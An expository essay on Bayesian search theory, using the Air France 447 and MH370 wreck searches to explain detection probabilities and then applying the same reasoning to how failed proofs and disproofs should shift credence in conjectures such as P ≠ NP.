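Before the two searches, the chance that one of them would find the wreck was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. This sum weights the detection probability in each cell by the original probability that the wreck was in that cell. The Scorpion analysts used this kind of sum as their overall measure of progress.

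A failed search changes nothing if d is 0, however long it took. If d is 1, the cell's probability drops to 0, and no later multiplication can raise it. An analyst who rules out a cell after a failed search is in effect assuming that d is 1, meaning that the search could not have missed the object if it were there.

### Detection functions

A detection function gives the detection probability for each amount of effort. Koopman originally chose 1 − exp(−Kz), where z is the effort and K measures how effective it is. With this function, a searcher who covers R square kilometres an hour and spends T hours in an area of A square kilometres has a detection probability of 1 − exp(−RT/A). At 2 square kilometres an hour, 50 hours in an area of 100 square kilometres gives 0.63, and 100 hours gives 0.86. Each further 50 hours multiplies the chance of having missed the object by 0.37.

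This formula assumes that each hour of searching brings a new chance of success. If the sensor is broken, or the object lies where the sensor cannot detect it, more searching won't find it. Richardson and Belkin therefore studied detection functions in which K is itself uncertain. In the simplest case, the sensor works with probability c and otherwise detects nothing, so the detection probability is c(1 − exp(−Kz)). If c = 0.8, this probability cannot exceed 0.8, however long the search continues.

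An overall chance of success is also an average over the map, so it can differ from the chance of finding the object where it really is. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) compares the two. In a case like one of Hong's, an object lies in one of two cells with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the sensor works equally well in both, with K = 1. The best division of four units of effort puts 2.35 in the first cell and 1.65 in the second. The searcher then expects to succeed with probability 0.87, but the true probability is 0.90 if the object is in the first cell and 0.81 if it is in the second.

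Hong proves that the best plan's true chance of success approaches 1 as effort grows without limit. The proof assumes that the true location is on the map and that the detection function approaches 1 as effort grows. Searches for two lost airliners show how either condition can fail.

### Air France 447: the map before the searches

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck. In July 2010 the French accident investigators, the BEA, asked analysts at the company Metron to compute where the wreck was likely to be, given everything known about the crash and every search that had failed. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the calculation.

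The aircraft had sent its last position by satellite, and its messages stopped about four minutes later. The BEA concluded that it could have flown at most 40 nautical miles (74 km) from that position, and the analysts gave the circle of that radius a probability of 1. Within it they combined three scenarios:

- With weight 0.35, the wreck was equally likely to be anywhere in the circle.
- With weight 0.35, it was probably near the last known position. In nine earlier accidents in which crews had lost control at cruising altitude, every aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began.
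- With weight 0.30, it was where the bodies recovered between 6 and 10 June had started to drift. The analysts simulated winds and currents to carry the bodies back to the time of the crash, but gave this scenario less weight because the currents were so uncertain.

The probability of a cell is the weighted average of its probabilities under the three scenarios. For example, if those probabilities were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02, the cell's probability would be 0.35 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.0235.

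Stone and colleagues later thought they had handled the drift wrongly. The bodies would have drifted from the crash site whatever brought the aircraft down, so the drift was evidence to apply to both of the first two scenarios rather than a rival to them. It would have been better to average those two scenarios with equal weights, then multiply the result at each location by the probability of the observed drift from there.

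The analysts represented the map by 75,000 points of equal weight. After each failed search, they multiplied each point's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights so that they added up to 1.

### Four failed searches, one after another

The first unsuccessful search was on the surface, where aircraft and ships looked for almost six days before they found any debris. For each point on the map, the analysts simulated where floating debris would have drifted and how close each flight had passed to it. They took detection probabilities from US Coast Guard tables for a four-man raft, which was roughly the size of the aircraft's galley, a large piece that the searchers eventually found. They then multiplied the chances of a miss on every leg of every flight to get q, the overall chance that the search would have found nothing.

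On these assumptions, six days without a find looked improbable. Stone and colleagues therefore assigned a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons, and replaced q, the chance of a miss at a given point, with 0.7 + 0.3q. For a point with q = 0.1, that chance rose to 0.73. Even if the aircraft had apparently covered a point perfectly, the point's weight relative to an unsearched point fell by only 30%.

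The reasoning was sensible, but it risks counting the failure twice. The 0.7 belongs in the formula only if an analyst would have had that much doubt before the search failed. If the analyst raised the figure because of the failure, applying the formula would use the same evidence again.

In the second search, from 10 June to 10 July 2009, two ships towed underwater microphones, mostly along the intended flight path, to listen for the two flight recorders. Each recorder had a beacon designed to send out sound pulses on contact with water. The analysts calculated a detection probability of at least 0.9 within 1,730 metres of a ship's track, based on the loudness of the beacons and the loss of sound in water. They set it at 0.9, their cap for every sensor, because in their experience estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' judgement tend to be optimistic.

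They also had to allow for damage to the beacons. Records of earlier crashes suggested that a single beacon survives with probability 0.8. The effect on the detection probability depends on whether the two beacons survive or fail together:

- If their survival is independent, both work with probability 0.64 and exactly one works with probability 0.32. The chance of hearing at least one is 0.99 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.92.
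- If they always survive or fail together, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The beacons might have been mounted close together, so the analysts gave the second case three times the weight of the first. This gave a detection probability of 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.77. They therefore multiplied the weight of each point within range of a track by 1 − 0.77 = 0.23.

In August 2009 a French ship searched a rectangle south of the last known position with side-looking sonar, which forms images of the sea floor from echoes. The sonar picked up objects as small as oil drums, and the analysts gave it a detection probability of 0.9.

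The fourth search, in April and May 2010, also used sonar. Oceanographers had traced the debris and bodies back to a rectangle north and west of the plane's last known position and described it as a 95% confidence zone. The searchers covered it, then searched further south and west. The analysts again assumed a 0.9 probability of detecting wreckage in the areas searched. *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, an earlier paper by Stone, Keller and colleagues, had used lower values of 0.5 and 0.1 for some difficult terrain.

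The oceanographers' 95% figure for the rectangle would have made it hard to learn from the failed search. After a search of the rectangle with a detection probability of 0.9 found nothing, anyone who accepted that figure would still have given it a probability of 0.095/0.145, or 0.66, of containing the wreck. Stone and colleagues had given their own drift calculation a weight of only 0.30.

### The silent beacons

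On 3 April 2011, a week into a new search, sonar revealed the wreck some 14,000 feet down, near the centre of the circle. The ships listening for the beacons had covered that area thoroughly. A recovered beacon produced no signal when the BEA connected it to a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues concluded that the crash had probably disabled both beacons.

If both beacons were dead, the ships would have heard nothing wherever the wreck was, so their failure to detect it was no evidence about its location. The calculation had nevertheless multiplied the weight of the correct location by 0.23, which cut its odds against an unsearched location by more than a factor of four. The update rule was correct, but the analysts had used a detection probability of 0.77 when the right figure for dead beacons was 0.

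In the earlier paper, the analysts put the chance that the underwater searches would have found the wreck at 0.41 after the acoustic search, 0.45 after the first sonar search and 0.58 after the second. Leaving out the acoustic search, which had listened for beacons that were probably silent, halved the final figure to 0.29.

The analysts had suspected this before the wreck was found, and had drawn a second map that left out the acoustic search. Keller (2015), in *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft*, reports that the BEA used the second map to plan the 2011 search. The wreck lay in one of that map's high-probability areas.

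Stone and colleagues present the search as a success for Bayesian methods, and say that planning the 2010 search without them delayed the discovery by up to a year. The statistician Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, is more cautious. Welsh notes that different searchers also had different information and beliefs, which may have mattered more than the technique. A Bayesian calculation reflects only the uncertainties that people put into it, and Welsh asks whether this one included any uncertainty about the scenario weights. Welsh also points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had assumed it could not be in an area already covered. The record supports this caution. The main map already included some chance of beacon failure, but the analysts produced the better map only because they had further doubts, which the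 main map left out.

### A joint distribution over sensor failure and location

With two maps, somebody has to choose between them. Stone and colleagues say it would have been better to compute a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of beacon state and wreck location. Adding up the probabilities for each location then gives a single map.

Suppose the ships listen over an area that contains the wreck with probability 0.6, and they hear nothing. The two beacons either both work or both fail, and they fail with probability 0.2 wherever the wreck lies. If they work and the wreck is in the area, the ships hear them with probability 0.9.

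| Wreck and beacons | Before | Chance of hearing nothing | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area, beacons working | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.085 |
| In the area, beacons dead | 0.12 | 1 | 0.211 |
| Elsewhere, beacons working | 0.32 | 1 | 0.563 |
| Elsewhere, beacons dead | 0.08 | 1 | 0.141 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by 0.568, the sum of the four products. The silence lowers the probability that the wreck is in the area from 0.6 to 0.296 and raises the probability that the beacons are dead from 0.2 to 0.352.

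For a single search, the joint distribution gives the same map as the ordinary update rule with an average detection probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Both put the probability of the area at 0.296. If the ships listen over the same area again, using 0.72 a second time would lower that probability to 0.105, which is too low because dead beacons would make the second silence as certain as the first. The joint distribution accounts for this and gives 0.238, while raising the probability of dead beacons to 0.381.

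The Air France calculation was open to the same error. For each search path that came within range of a point, it multiplied the chance of having missed wreckage there by 0.23. Two such paths would reduce that chance to about 0.05. But the analysts' own figures implied a probability of 0.16 that both beacons were dead, so no number of passes should have reduced the chance of a miss below that.

Their figures also show roughly how much the failed searches should have increased their suspicion that the beacons were dead. All the underwater searches together had a 0.71 chance of finding nothing if the beacons were dead, compared with 0.42 overall. The probability of dead beacons should therefore have risen from 0.16 to 0.16 × 0.71/0.42, or about 0.27. That is still far from certain, so a joint distribution built on the same survival records would not have revealed that the beacons were dead,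 but it would have kept more probability in the right area. The analysts could have entered their further doubts as a higher starting probability of beacon failure.

A joint distribution also helps choose the next sensor. After the silence in the example, listening over the area again with fresh batteries would succeed with probability 0.085 × 0.9, or about 0.08. Sonar with the same detection probability of 0.9 doesn't need the beacons, so it would succeed with probability 0.296 × 0.9, or about 0.27.

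### MH370 and doubt about the map

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard, and searchers have still not found the main wreck. Its location was much more uncertain than that of Air France 447. Keller compares a circle of 17,240 square kilometres for Air France 447 with areas of 60,000 to 1,120,000 square kilometres for MH370. The last radar fix came six hours before the end of the flight. For those six hours, investigators had little evidence except the aircraft's automatic exchanges with a communications satellite. The last exchange placed it somewhere on the seventh arc, a long curve across the southern Indian Ocean whose points are all equally far from the satellite.

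The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the underwater search for MH370, which covered more than 120,000 square kilometres before governments suspended it in January 2017. The ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017) rates the chance of recognising the debris field at over 95% where the sonar data were good, about 70% where the terrain was difficult, and zero where data were missing. Searchers covered 48% of the difficult areas at least twice. They sent an autonomous vehicle into some areas that the towed sonar had covered badly. If the first vehicle missed the wreck, a different vehicle on a different course is less likely to miss it for the same reason.

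As the search went on without success, the analysts revised their assumptions about the flight as well as the map. Their model of the aircraft's path allowed for five autopilot modes, which they treated as equally likely at first. The ATSB's *MH370* (2016), the report of a meeting of experts, explains that the satellite data favoured two of these modes, and that both generally led to the southern end of the search area. When the searchers had covered most of that end without finding the wreck, the update favoured the other three modes, which led further north. Stone and colleagues recommended the same joint reasoning for the beacons, with the beacon state in place of the autopilot mode.

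The experts at the meeting agreed on a further 25,000 square kilometres to search, mostly to the north. They said that if the wreck was not there, the existing analysis would offer no other promising area. In 2018 the company Ocean Infinity searched immediately north of the previous area and also found nothing (ATSB, *MH370 search overview*). In 2025 Malaysia approved another search by the company at a new 15,000-square-kilometre site. About 7,400 square kilometres remained to be searched in June 2026 (ABC News, *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families' hopes alive*, 2026). The company resumed work on 6 December 2026, for 60 days spread over a longer period (ABC News, *Malaysia resumes search for MH370 airliner missing for 12 years*, 2026). It will receive $70 million if it finds the wreck and nothing otherwise (Schuler, *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing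 Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370*, 2026).

If the probabilities of a map's cells add up to 1, a failed search can only move probability from one cell to another. The analyst remains certain that the object is somewhere on the map, however many searches fail. To learn that the map may be wrong, the analyst has to include that possibility from the start, as an extra cell that no planned search will reach.

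Suppose an analyst looking for a wreck assigns a probability of 0.7 to its being in the area searched first, 0.2 to its being elsewhere on the map, and 0.1 to its being off the map because some assumption behind the map is false. If the wreck is in the first area, the first search has a 0.95 probability of finding it. A second search then covers the rest of the map equally well.

| Position of the wreck | At the start | After the first failure | After the second failure |
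|---|---|---|---|
| First search area | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Rest of the map | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Outside the map | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The first failed search is mostly a reason to search the rest of the map, but after the second, the map is more likely than not to be wrong. An analyst who had ruled out an error in the map from the start would instead divide the probability between the two searched areas, with 0.78 in the first, and the obvious plan would be to search that area again.

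The second failure also raises the probability that the first search missed the wreck from 0.10 to 0.24. Some researchers take this possibility seriously for MH370. *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the engineer Richard Godfrey, who says that difficult terrain, limited sonar coverage and acoustic shadows may have hidden the wreckage in areas already surveyed.

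We cannot tell from the failures alone which assumption is false. How likely each one is to be false depends on how doubtful it was beforehand and how well its falsehood would explain the failures. One assumption behind the MH370 map is that nobody was flying the aircraft at the end. A pilot who ran out of fuel at 40,000 feet could have glided more than 100 nautical miles, far beyond the 25 nautical miles on either side of the arc that the experts recommended searching in 2016. A long glide would explain why the searches failed, but there is separate evidence against it. A recovered section of wing flap was probably retracted when it broke off, which makes a controlled landing on water unlikely. The last satellite signals also imply that the aircraft was falling at 13,800 feet a minute or more, although that figure assumes that the satellite equipment was still receiving valid data about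 the aircraft's track and speed.

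## What failed proofs and failed disproofs say about a conjecture

An attempt to prove a conjecture can succeed only if the conjecture is true, and an attempt to disprove it, such as a search for a counterexample, can succeed only if it is false. Let q_T be the detection probability of the proof attempts made so far, meaning the chance that they would have succeeded if the conjecture were true. Let q_F be the chance that the disproof attempts made so far would have succeeded if it were false.

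Suppose an AI starts with credence p, and both kinds of attempt fail. This can happen in two ways:

- The claim is true and the proof attempts missed a proof, with probability p(1 − q_T).
- The claim is false and the disproof attempts missed a disproof, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q_F).

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (1 − q_T)/(1 − q_F)

A credence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If q_T = 0.3 and q_F = 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so the odds rise to 7 to 1 and the credence rises to 0.875. If the two values are swapped, the credence instead falls from 0.8 to about 0.70. The table gives more cases, all starting from 0.8.

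| q_T | q_F | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 2.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.80 |

Failure is therefore evidence only to the extent that q_T and q_F differ. An AI that fails after searching equally well for a proof and a disproof has learned nothing about whether the claim is true. An AI also learns almost nothing from attempts that had almost no chance of success, whether it was seeking a proof or a disproof.

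When both searches fail, the change in credence depends on how likely the proof search was to succeed if the claim is true, and how likely the disproof search was to succeed if it is false. In the first row these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, so the credence rises. They are easy to confuse with the overall probabilities of finding a proof, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and a disproof, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A proof was twice as likely overall only because the AI already believed the claim.

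The same figures provide a check on the rule. The AI's credence ends at 1 with probability 0.24, at 0 with probability 0.12 and at 0.875 with probability 0.64, so its expected credence is 0.8, where it started. An AI that expects a week of attempts to raise its credence on average has made a mistake, and should either raise its credence now or revise its estimates of q_T and q_F.

A forum post, *What should a Bayesian do given probability of proving X*, proposes a different rule, which divides the chance that somebody will prove the claim by the chance that somebody will either prove or disprove it. With the figures above, this gives 0.24/0.36, or 0.67, instead of 0.8. That would be the right credence for someone who learns that either a proof or a disproof is in print, but not which one. The rule agrees with the AI's own credence only when q_T = q_F. It does worst in a case the post itself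 raises, where people might disprove a claim but could never prove it. The rule assigns such a claim a probability of 0, however plausible the claim is.

### Claims that the axioms cannot settle

If a claim is undecidable, attempts to prove it and attempts to disprove it are both certain to fail. A claim with the same checkable form as Euler's conjecture must be true if it is undecidable. Suppose the starting credence of 0.8 in such a claim includes 0.05 for the case where it is undecidable. If the claim is provable, the proof attempts would have succeeded with probability 0.32.

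| Status of the claim | Before | Chance that all attempts fail | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and provable | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.797 |
| True and undecidable | 0.05 | 1 | 0.078 |
| False | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.125 |

The probabilities of the two kinds of truth still add up to 0.875, because the chances of finding a proof, 0.32 for provable claims and 0 for undecidable ones, average out to q_T = 0.3. Undecidability therefore needs no new rule, but it limits q_T. If the claim is true, even a perfect search for proofs would succeed with probability 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94. If perfect searches for a proof and a disproof both failed, the claim would have to be undecidable and therefore true.

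For the twin prime conjecture, the table needs a fourth row for the case where the conjecture is false and undecidable. If perfect searches then found neither a proof nor a disproof, the AI would be left with the odds of true versus false that it had originally assigned to the undecidable case. No further attempt from the same axioms could change those odds.

### Attempts that share a method

An AI seldom makes one attempt. It makes hundreds, and it is tempting to multiply their chances of failure together. Suppose the claim is true and the AI tries a method that is either suited to the problem, in which case each attempt succeeds half the time, or unsuited, in which case it never succeeds. The two cases are equally likely. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.25, so independence would suggest that five attempts all fail with probability 0.75⁵, or 0.24. The correct figure is

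½ × (½)⁵ + ½ × 1 = 0.52

This makes q_T 0.48 rather than 0.76. If the AI has made no disproof attempts, five failed proof attempts lower a credence of 0.8 to 0.67, whereas assuming independence would lower it to 0.49. Another thousand attempts with the same method would hardly matter, because the chance that they all fail never drops below one half. The Air France 447 analysts had the same problem when they counted each pass over a pair of possibly dead beacons as a fresh chance to hear them.

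The failures are, however, strong evidence against the method. After five of them, the probability that it suits the problem is 0.03, and a sixth attempt would succeed with probability 0.015. A different method with the same initial prospects would succeed with probability 0.25. Five failures with five unrelated methods would give the full likelihood ratio of 0.24.

Recent successes have also come in clusters, as one would expect if the method matters more than the number of attempts. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson found their techniques similar, as far as he could yet tell (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the research programme Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed for such questions. Counting each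 year of that programme as an independent attempt would have greatly overstated q_T.

### Where the comparison with a sea search fails

The Air France analysts could work out detection probabilities from ships' tracks and the range of a sensor. Nobody has a comparable way to work out how likely a search was to find a proof. A computer can go through all proofs up to some length, but an alphabet of 50 symbols already gives about 10³⁴ strings of 20 symbols, and most interesting proofs are far longer. Even a short proof can be hard to find. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. According to *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the mathematician Ben Green cut the proof to five pages, and Abhishek Saha asked why mathematicians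 had missed it for decades. Before October, it would have seemed reasonable to argue that experts would already have found a five-page proof.

An estimate of q_T can also leave out a whole type of proof. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, measures how fast the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows with n. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a method showing that ω is at most 2.25, and on 24 November it proved that 2.25 is optimal. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch writes that he had expected either a further improvement or a long period without one, "perhaps 23 days or 35 days given current AI", which would have made him think that 2.25 might be optimal. "It never occurred to me that 2.25 would be *proven optimal*", he writes.

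Gasarch's rule about silence would have led him to the right answer, because AI had been improving such results so quickly that 35 days without progress was informative. Much longer silences have been less informative, because the length of a silence matters only insofar as somebody was likely to break it. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts that a 1976 method for one version of the travelling salesman problem finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some researchers tried to prove that no fast method could do better unless P = NP. For 44 years nobody proved this or found a better method, until Nathan Klein and colleagues lowered the 1.5 by 1/10³⁶ in 2020.

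Mathematicians rarely publish their failures. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems given to it. Someone without a list of the failures cannot tell whether the AI tried a particular conjecture and failed or never tried it.

Successes can go unreported too. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes suspicions that AI companies are withholding results that would endanger encryption. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that they hold at least one. Outsiders can't distinguish a secret disproof from a failed attempt, so their q_F should be the chance that somebody would have found a disproof and published it. If the chance of finding one is 0.5 and the chance of then publishing it is 0.6, q_F is 0.3,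 and public silence multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.43, compared with 2 if any disproof found were certain to be published.

As the forum post mentions in a footnote, mathematicians take an interest only in conjectures without an obvious counterexample. Because of this selection effect, an AI that starts from the share of published conjectures that turn out true has already used the fact that the easy searches for counterexamples failed. It should include in q_F only what its own search adds to those searches.

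Progress on a proof is harder to measure than a ship's progress in scanning a rectangle. A proof with nine of its ten steps complete may be no nearer to completion than one with none, if the tenth step is the whole difficulty. A public project at pequalnp.com has had AI agents working on P versus NP since 22 November 2026, with Lean checking every claim. After about twenty hours, Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, counted 5,369 agent sessions, 457 checked lemmas and five refuted claims, and saw no sign in them that an answer was closer. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) reports that agents can earn credit for refuting one another's ideas, which is sensible because one counterexample can save all the other agents from a false lead.

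A checked lemma changes the credence in P ≠ NP only if the agents' chance of proving it depended on whether P ≠ NP is true. Most lemmas would have been equally provable either way. How an attempt fails can be more informative. Gowers remarks that a good way to prove a true statement is to try to disprove it and examine why the attempts fail. If every candidate counterexample to a conjecture fails for the same reason, that reason may be the core of a proof, and the AI should raise its credence by more than the failures alone would justify.

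### Can failure bear on a fixed truth?

A failed proof attempt is evidence against a conjecture because an attempt is more likely to fail if the claim is false and there is no proof to find. It can lower the credence even though the claim's truth is fixed, because the credence, as with the covered coin, describes what the reasoner knows.

A better objection is that failure is evidence only about the searcher. The objection is right in the following case. Suppose the AI does not know whether it is strong or weak at problems of this type, and thinks each equally likely. Whether the claim is true or false, the AI would settle it with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.05 if it is weak. After a failure, the probability that it is strong drops from 0.5 to 0.17, but its credence in the claim does not change.

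Failing to prove or disprove a claim should change an AI's credence in it if the AI is better at one side than the other. Suppose an AI has credence 0.8 in a claim and thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong AI would prove a true claim with probability 0.8 but disprove a false one with probability only 0.2, while a weak AI would succeed with probability 0.05 on either side. Failure on both sides lowers the probability that the AI is strong from 0.5 to 0.25, and lowers its credence in the claim from 0.8 to 0.72. If the AI had known it was strong, its credence in the claim would have fallen to 0.5. If it had known it was weak, its credence would have stayed at 0.8. The less an AI knows about its own ability, the more a failure changes its estimate of that ability, and the less it changes its credence in the claim.

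### Failed algorithms as failed disproofs of P ≠ NP

The P versus NP problem shows how hard it is to estimate q_T and q_F for a real conjecture. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible one. The problem was still open as of that post, on 3 December 2026, though most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP.

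Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP and so disprove P ≠ NP. Everyone who has looked for a fast way to draw up timetables or plan delivery routes has therefore attempted a disproof, knowingly or not, and all of them have failed.

A note Gasarch wrote about two years ago bears on how large a q_F these failures justify. It explained why he believed P ≠ NP and three other claims that some problem is hard. For each claim, his first reason was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without finding one, which he called "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". In October 2026 AI refuted the three claims other than P ≠ NP, and in November he published the note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

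| Claim | Time needed if the claim were true | What AI found |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM: finding three of n whole numbers that add up to 0 is hard | about n² | n^1.9992 |
| APSP: finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points is hard | about n³ | n^2.9995 |
| Exponential time hypothesis (ETH): 3-SAT with n variables is hard | 2^(cn) for some c above 0 | 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) |

3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. Researchers had worked hard on 3-SAT in particular and still missed an algorithm that exists.

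The algorithms that researchers missed have no practical use. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 steps is about 1% fewer than n², before counting overhead. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory. A search for algorithms that work in practice would have had almost no chance of finding these.

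The 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was not especially deep. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists two simpler proofs that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports another a month later. Perhaps few people had looked for such an algorithm, since most experts believed ETH. A widely believed claim can go unrefuted for years because hardly anyone is trying to refute it.

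The same weakness affects the evidence for P ≠ NP. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. An AI should therefore treat a usable algorithm and an unusable one as separate ways for P ≠ NP to be false. In the following example, with invented figures, past searches would have found a usable algorithm with probability 0.9 if one existed, and an unusable one with probability 0.1. Past attempts to prove P ≠ NP would have succeeded with probability 0.05 if it were true.

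| Possibility | Before | Chance that all attempts fail | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| P = NP, with a usable algorithm | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| P = NP, with only unusable algorithms | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Failed attempts to find a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems make it very unlikely that one fast enough to use exists, but they barely lower the probability of one too slow to use. An AI should therefore answer more confidently when a user asks whether encryption is safe from a proof that P = NP than when a user asks whether P ≠ NP.

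Gasarch found another reason more compelling, which is that a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. This also strengthens the argument from failed searches, because people in many fields have had reason to look for such an algorithm. There are tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, but only 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM. The methods people tried on NP-complete problems were probably more varied than those of a few specialists, so their failures overlap less as evidence.

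According to 凤凰网, the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman thought that the short proof about Landau–Siegel zeros strongly suggested P ≠ NP, because experts had failed to find the proof for decades but could check it in hours. This is weak evidence. If P = NP through an algorithm that nobody has discovered, mathematicians would have had just as much trouble finding the proof, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

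### How much the results of 2026 should change

Aaronson put his credence in P ≠ NP at 97%, lowered it to 95% after the refutation of ETH, and raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. These credences correspond to odds of roughly 32, 19 and 24 to 1, so the two results had likelihood ratios of about 0.59 and 1.26.

The drop can be justified, though it may look too small, because Aaronson learned more than that ETH is false. He learned that AI had found a particular, extremely slow algorithm by October 2026, which P = NP would not have guaranteed. If the chance of such a discovery was 0.17 given P = NP and 0.10 given P ≠ NP, the likelihood ratio for P ≠ NP is 0.59, as Aaronson's figures imply. If he had learned only that ETH is false, which follows from P = NP, the ratio would have been the probability that ETH is false given P ≠ NP. Somebody who had put that probability at 0.2 should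 then have gone from 97% to 87%.

The details of the algorithm are another reason to change the credence only modestly. Fortnow explains that it brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A comparable improvement for everything in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. The new algorithm is far slower than that, and a polynomial-time algorithm would have to be faster still.

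VP ≠ VNP concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. A computer can find the determinant in polynomial time. Anthropic proved that building the permanent from additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, which is more than any polynomial. The result resembles P ≠ NP but doesn't imply it. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow warns that calculations restricted to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary computation. Raising the credence in P ≠ NP by one percentage point seems about right for an analogy of that strength.

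### Barrier theorems and the failed proofs

Researchers have also failed for more than fifty years to prove P ≠ NP. This failure does not count heavily against the claim, because three barrier theorems each show that a whole family of techniques cannot settle the question.

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the relativization barrier in 1975. Their argument uses oracles, imaginary subroutines that answer certain questions in a single step. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) summarises it. With some oracles attached to every computer, P = NP, and with others, P ≠ NP. Many classical arguments, such as those in which one program simulates another step by step, remain valid whichever oracle is attached. If such an argument proved P ≠ NP, it would also prove P ≠ NP for an oracle with which P = NP, a contradiction. For the same reason,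 arguments of this type cannot prove P = NP.

The natural proofs barrier, from 1994, concerns attempts to prove that a problem needs large circuits. Most of these attempts rely on finding a property that is quick to test and that most functions have but no easily computed function has. A test for this property would distinguish truly random functions from pseudorandom ones, which look random but are easy to compute. Much of cryptography relies on nobody being able to do this. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but no proof of this type can show it. The algebrization barrier, from 2008, extends the relativization barrier to techniques that also translate logical formulas into polynomials.

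When a barrier blocks an attempt, q_T is 0, and the attempt's failure is no evidence against P ≠ NP. A researcher in 1972, a year after the question was posed, could reasonably have given such an attempt some chance of success and lowered their credence in P ≠ NP when it failed. The barrier theorems show that the detection probability was 0, as it was for the silent beacons, so the researcher should reverse the reduction.

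There is reason to think q_T has been small even without the barriers. According to 凤凰网, Fortnow advised would-be solvers in June 2026 to start by proving that no algorithm solves SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, in time proportional to n², and added that they would fail at that too. P ≠ NP implies this weaker claim, so methods that cannot prove the weaker claim had little chance of proving P ≠ NP.

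Because q_T is close to 0, the likelihood ratio for P ≠ NP is roughly 1/(1 − q_F), which is at least 1. The failed proofs and failed disproofs together therefore favour P ≠ NP, by an amount that depends almost entirely on how good the searches for algorithms have been.

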